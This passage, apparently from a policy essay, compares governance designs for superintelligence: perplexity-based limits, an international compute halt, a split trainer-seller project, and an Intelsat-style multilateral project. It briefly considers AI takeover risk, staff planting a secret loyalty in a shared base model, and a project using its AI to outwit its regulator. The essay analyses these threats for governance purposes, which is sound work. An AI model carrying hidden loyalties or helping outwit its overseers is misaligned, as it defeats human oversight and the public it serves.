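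A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next fragment of a text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the loss. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own unpublished code was about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. These figures come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

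Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. An independent body could fix that by testing every model on the same secret text. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that loss measures only pre-training, and developers can make a model much more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful outputs. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A cap on pre-training might therefore push companies to expand reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

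In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on OpenAI's essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right if the companies set the limits, measure their own models and decide when their safeguards are good enough. But a limit that rises when safeguards improve can still be a real limit if someone other than the developer judges the safeguards. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays do not provide for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

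Someone would also have to punish violations, because inspections alone do not deter cheating. If a company expects to gain G by passing the limit undetected and to lose L if inspectors catch it, it has an incentive to cheat unless the chance of being caught is at least G/(G + L). Inspectors therefore have to catch half of all violations when the gain equals the loss, and 90% when reaching superintelligence first seems worth nine times the penalty. Few fines could match that gain, so the enforcer would probably need the power to cut off a company's chips or close its data centres.

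An enforcer of common limits on AI companies would be powerful, but it would not have superintelligence. The limits would also make it harder for a company to stage a coup, because no company could lawfully get far ahead and its rivals would have models good enough to expose it. The limits would do less to prevent misuse unless they also covered who could use each model.

The companies may not accept strict limits when the time comes. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI and that American companies and officials fear falling behind China. There is some evidence that a company will pause voluntarily, since OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost". But a company that pauses while its competitors continue has a reason to resume early.

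### A halt with inspectors

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky and Soares, want to set the common limit low enough to prevent superintelligence. They think anything less than a halt is unacceptable while nobody knows how to align it. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would eventually include almost every country.

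The agreement would limit the total number of arithmetic operations developers could use to train a model. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two open models released in 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. People could go on using existing models, and the coalition would encourage narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

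Any cluster of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A hundred such clusters working together could reach the upper threshold in a week. This is why Scher and colleagues want not only to track new chips but also to have intelligence agencies and police find existing ones.

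Counting chips would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. A given capability would need less than 0.5% as much computing power after five years, on the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Authorities would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

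Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their proposed restrictions also conflict with openness more than any other part of their plan, because officials would decide which ideas researchers could explore and monitor whether they complied.

The halt would not require any state to build advanced AI, but it would require a great deal of central power. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern it. If a country broke the rules, the coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting that country's project. Scher and colleagues think international enforcement is necessary because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

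One reply to the charge of authoritarianism is that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers might be able to control it. But someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would see governments gaining new powers over researchers now to prevent a distant danger.

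The plan also depends on stopping early enough, because it restricts training but leaves people fairly free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could already automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a halt agreed now might need some of those controls from the start.

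Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only when the danger had passed. The conditions might include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A halt could therefore merely postpone the question of who should build superintelligence.

### One trainer and many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson mention a strict version of the divided project, in which a single Western trainer would do only pre-training and safety testing, while more than five companies competed to adapt and sell its models. The trainer could not sell anything, charge monopoly prices or use its AI for lobbying. For similar reasons, many countries separate the electricity grid from the companies that sell power.

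The design is meant to stop Western companies from cutting safety work to win a race in pre-training. Kaplan's figures suggest that the race could move to reinforcement learning, where the companies would still compete. The government could give the project a monopoly on large-scale reinforcement learning too, but then the companies would have less to do and the project would have more power. Alternatively, a regulator could limit the companies' later training, but a regulator that can do that might also be able to limit their pre-training without a merger.

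A ban on selling products would limit the project's commercial power much more than its ability to stage a coup. Its staff would still get access to the best models first, including AI agents that help with research. They could also plant a secret loyalty in the single base model on which every company's products were built. The project might be able to use its models to outwit its regulator, which a grid company cannot do with its wires.

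Sharing models quickly would reduce this advantage. If the project had to give the companies each new model within six months, outsiders would normally be only slightly behind. During an intelligence explosion, however, six months could be an enormous lead, so the rule would have to limit the gap in capability and make the project wait when the gap grew too large. A strong outside regulator would still have to measure that gap. The design also would not stop other countries from racing.

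### A project with several owners

A multilateral project would have a single builder, but several countries would share control of it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes one based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Others, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. That is a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed halt, because Forethought wants to control the transition to superintelligence rather than prevent it.

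The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would follow shares, so the United States could win every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what values it has and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

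Selling shares to companies and individuals, who would have no votes, could weaken this check. If they bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%, enough for a major decision. The only formal obstacle would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which Forethought's own draft treaty leaves out.

Physical checks might matter more than votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If the US government objected to that, Forethought suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

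The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights. One way to divide a secret is to treat it as the point where a line crosses an axis, and give each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line, and so the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing about it. More complicated curves can require six of nine holders to combine their points. This would protect a stored model from theft by any one country. But the project normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government could still try to seize the data centre where it was running.

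The project would reduce racing among its members, and it would control misuse by deciding who could use its models. Countries outside it would receive some of the profits, access to its released models and promises to respect their sovereignty, giving them less reason to steal its models or race against it. If those benefits were not enough, the race would continue. As *AGI and World Government* implies, a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain would also face few outside checks if it turned against the rest of the world.

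Forethought would have the members negotiate a permanent arrangement by 2045, or within five years of AGI if that came sooner. Five years could be far too long, because the other founders' strongest leverage is their ability to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, and superintelligence might make both unnecessary. Forethought presents the proposal as unfinished. It tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but has become more hesitant, partly because it now thinks commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. It also worries that such a project would concentrate more power than well-regulated private development.

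### The power to forbid and the power to build

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez rejected the trade-off behind all these designs, arguing that people were wrongly choosing between a few powerful laboratories and the unrestricted spread of dangerous models. They want new non-profit institutions, with lasting support from governments, companies and philanthropists, to do frontier research in the public interest. Trusted researchers could study the inside of models without publishing the weights. Similarly, in medicine, private companies develop drugs but outsiders help decide whether they are safe.

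Asawa and Gonzalez are right that outside inspection requires neither a monopoly nor open release. Independent experts would also help with most of the designs above, because somebody has to judge safeguards and set thresholds. But an institution that understands a dangerous training run may not be able to stop it. Asawa and Gonzalez say they have no exact answer and leave geopolitics for another time.

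The hard case is a developer that has chips, money and skilled staff and refuses to stop. Any authority able to stop it must be stronger than it is, and a worldwide limit would need an authority stronger than any country that might break it. Alex Chalmers defends decentralisation but, according to Belshaw's summary, argues that it works only within a framework that can coordinate local groups and intervene when things go wrong. So there is a trade-off between safety and decentralisation for binding limits, even if there is none for research and inspection.

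However, the power to stop a developer from building superintelligence is much less dangerous than the power to build it. A body that can only forbid training has no superintelligence to replace soldiers, officials or voters with. It still depends on people who can refuse its orders, and a legislature can cut its budget. If it forbids a safe training run by mistake, someone can carry out the run later. Several bodies can share the power to forbid, as in Buterin's plan, whereas people who share a superintelligence must worry that one of them will seize it.

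In the earlier model, with the risk of extinction or AI takeover starting at 50%, the future had a value of 0.504 under a merger. Under an authority that only forbids things, the value would be 0.506, even if the authority cut that risk by half as much as the merger and doubled the chance of tyranny to 10%. The figures are invented, but they show that such an authority can be worth choosing even if it is considerably less effective at reducing the risk.

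The distinction between forbidding and building fails when the authority forbids selectively. An office that stops every developer except one has in effect chosen who will build superintelligence, even if it never trains a model itself. Armed forces are the most likely exception, since governments usually exempt them from safety rules. To forbid development without helping anyone to build, an authority would have to apply the ban to its own members first and let their rivals inspect them.

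It also does not protect people from ordinary oppression. Governments have persecuted dissidents without superintelligence, and inspectors who question researchers and search for hidden chips could help them do it again. Limiting inspection to large data centres would avoid much of this danger. As algorithms improved, though, inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller computers, or stop more research, to enforce the same limit. They might also say that they needed the best AI to detect violators, and an authority that received it could do more than forbid.

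The answer to the objection about concentrated enforcers therefore holds only for a limited time. As long as frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, a few governments could enforce a limit without watching most people or owning the best AI. The longer the limit lasted, the more the enforcer would resemble the authority that opponents of centralisation fear. The table compares the designs, assuming governments carry them out as planned.

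| Design | Racing | Misuse | Coup risk | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D/acc defences | Little effect | Lower where defence keeps up | Little added | High, though some attacks are not reversible |
| Soft pause | Slows everyone at once | Limits large-scale use for a time | Low while nobody is exempt | High, since signing can resume |
| Common limits | Lower if penalties exceed the gains | Depends on rules about access | Low while rivals stay close | High while the enforcer lacks frontier AI |
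| International halt | Very low, except for secret projects | Current models remain | Low, but surveillance may grow | Good at first, worse as enforcement spreads |
| Split project | May move to later training | One standard for base models | High inside the project | Poor if others lose the ability to train |
| Multilateral project | Low among members | Central control of access | Lower than in a national project | Poor once members lose their leverage |
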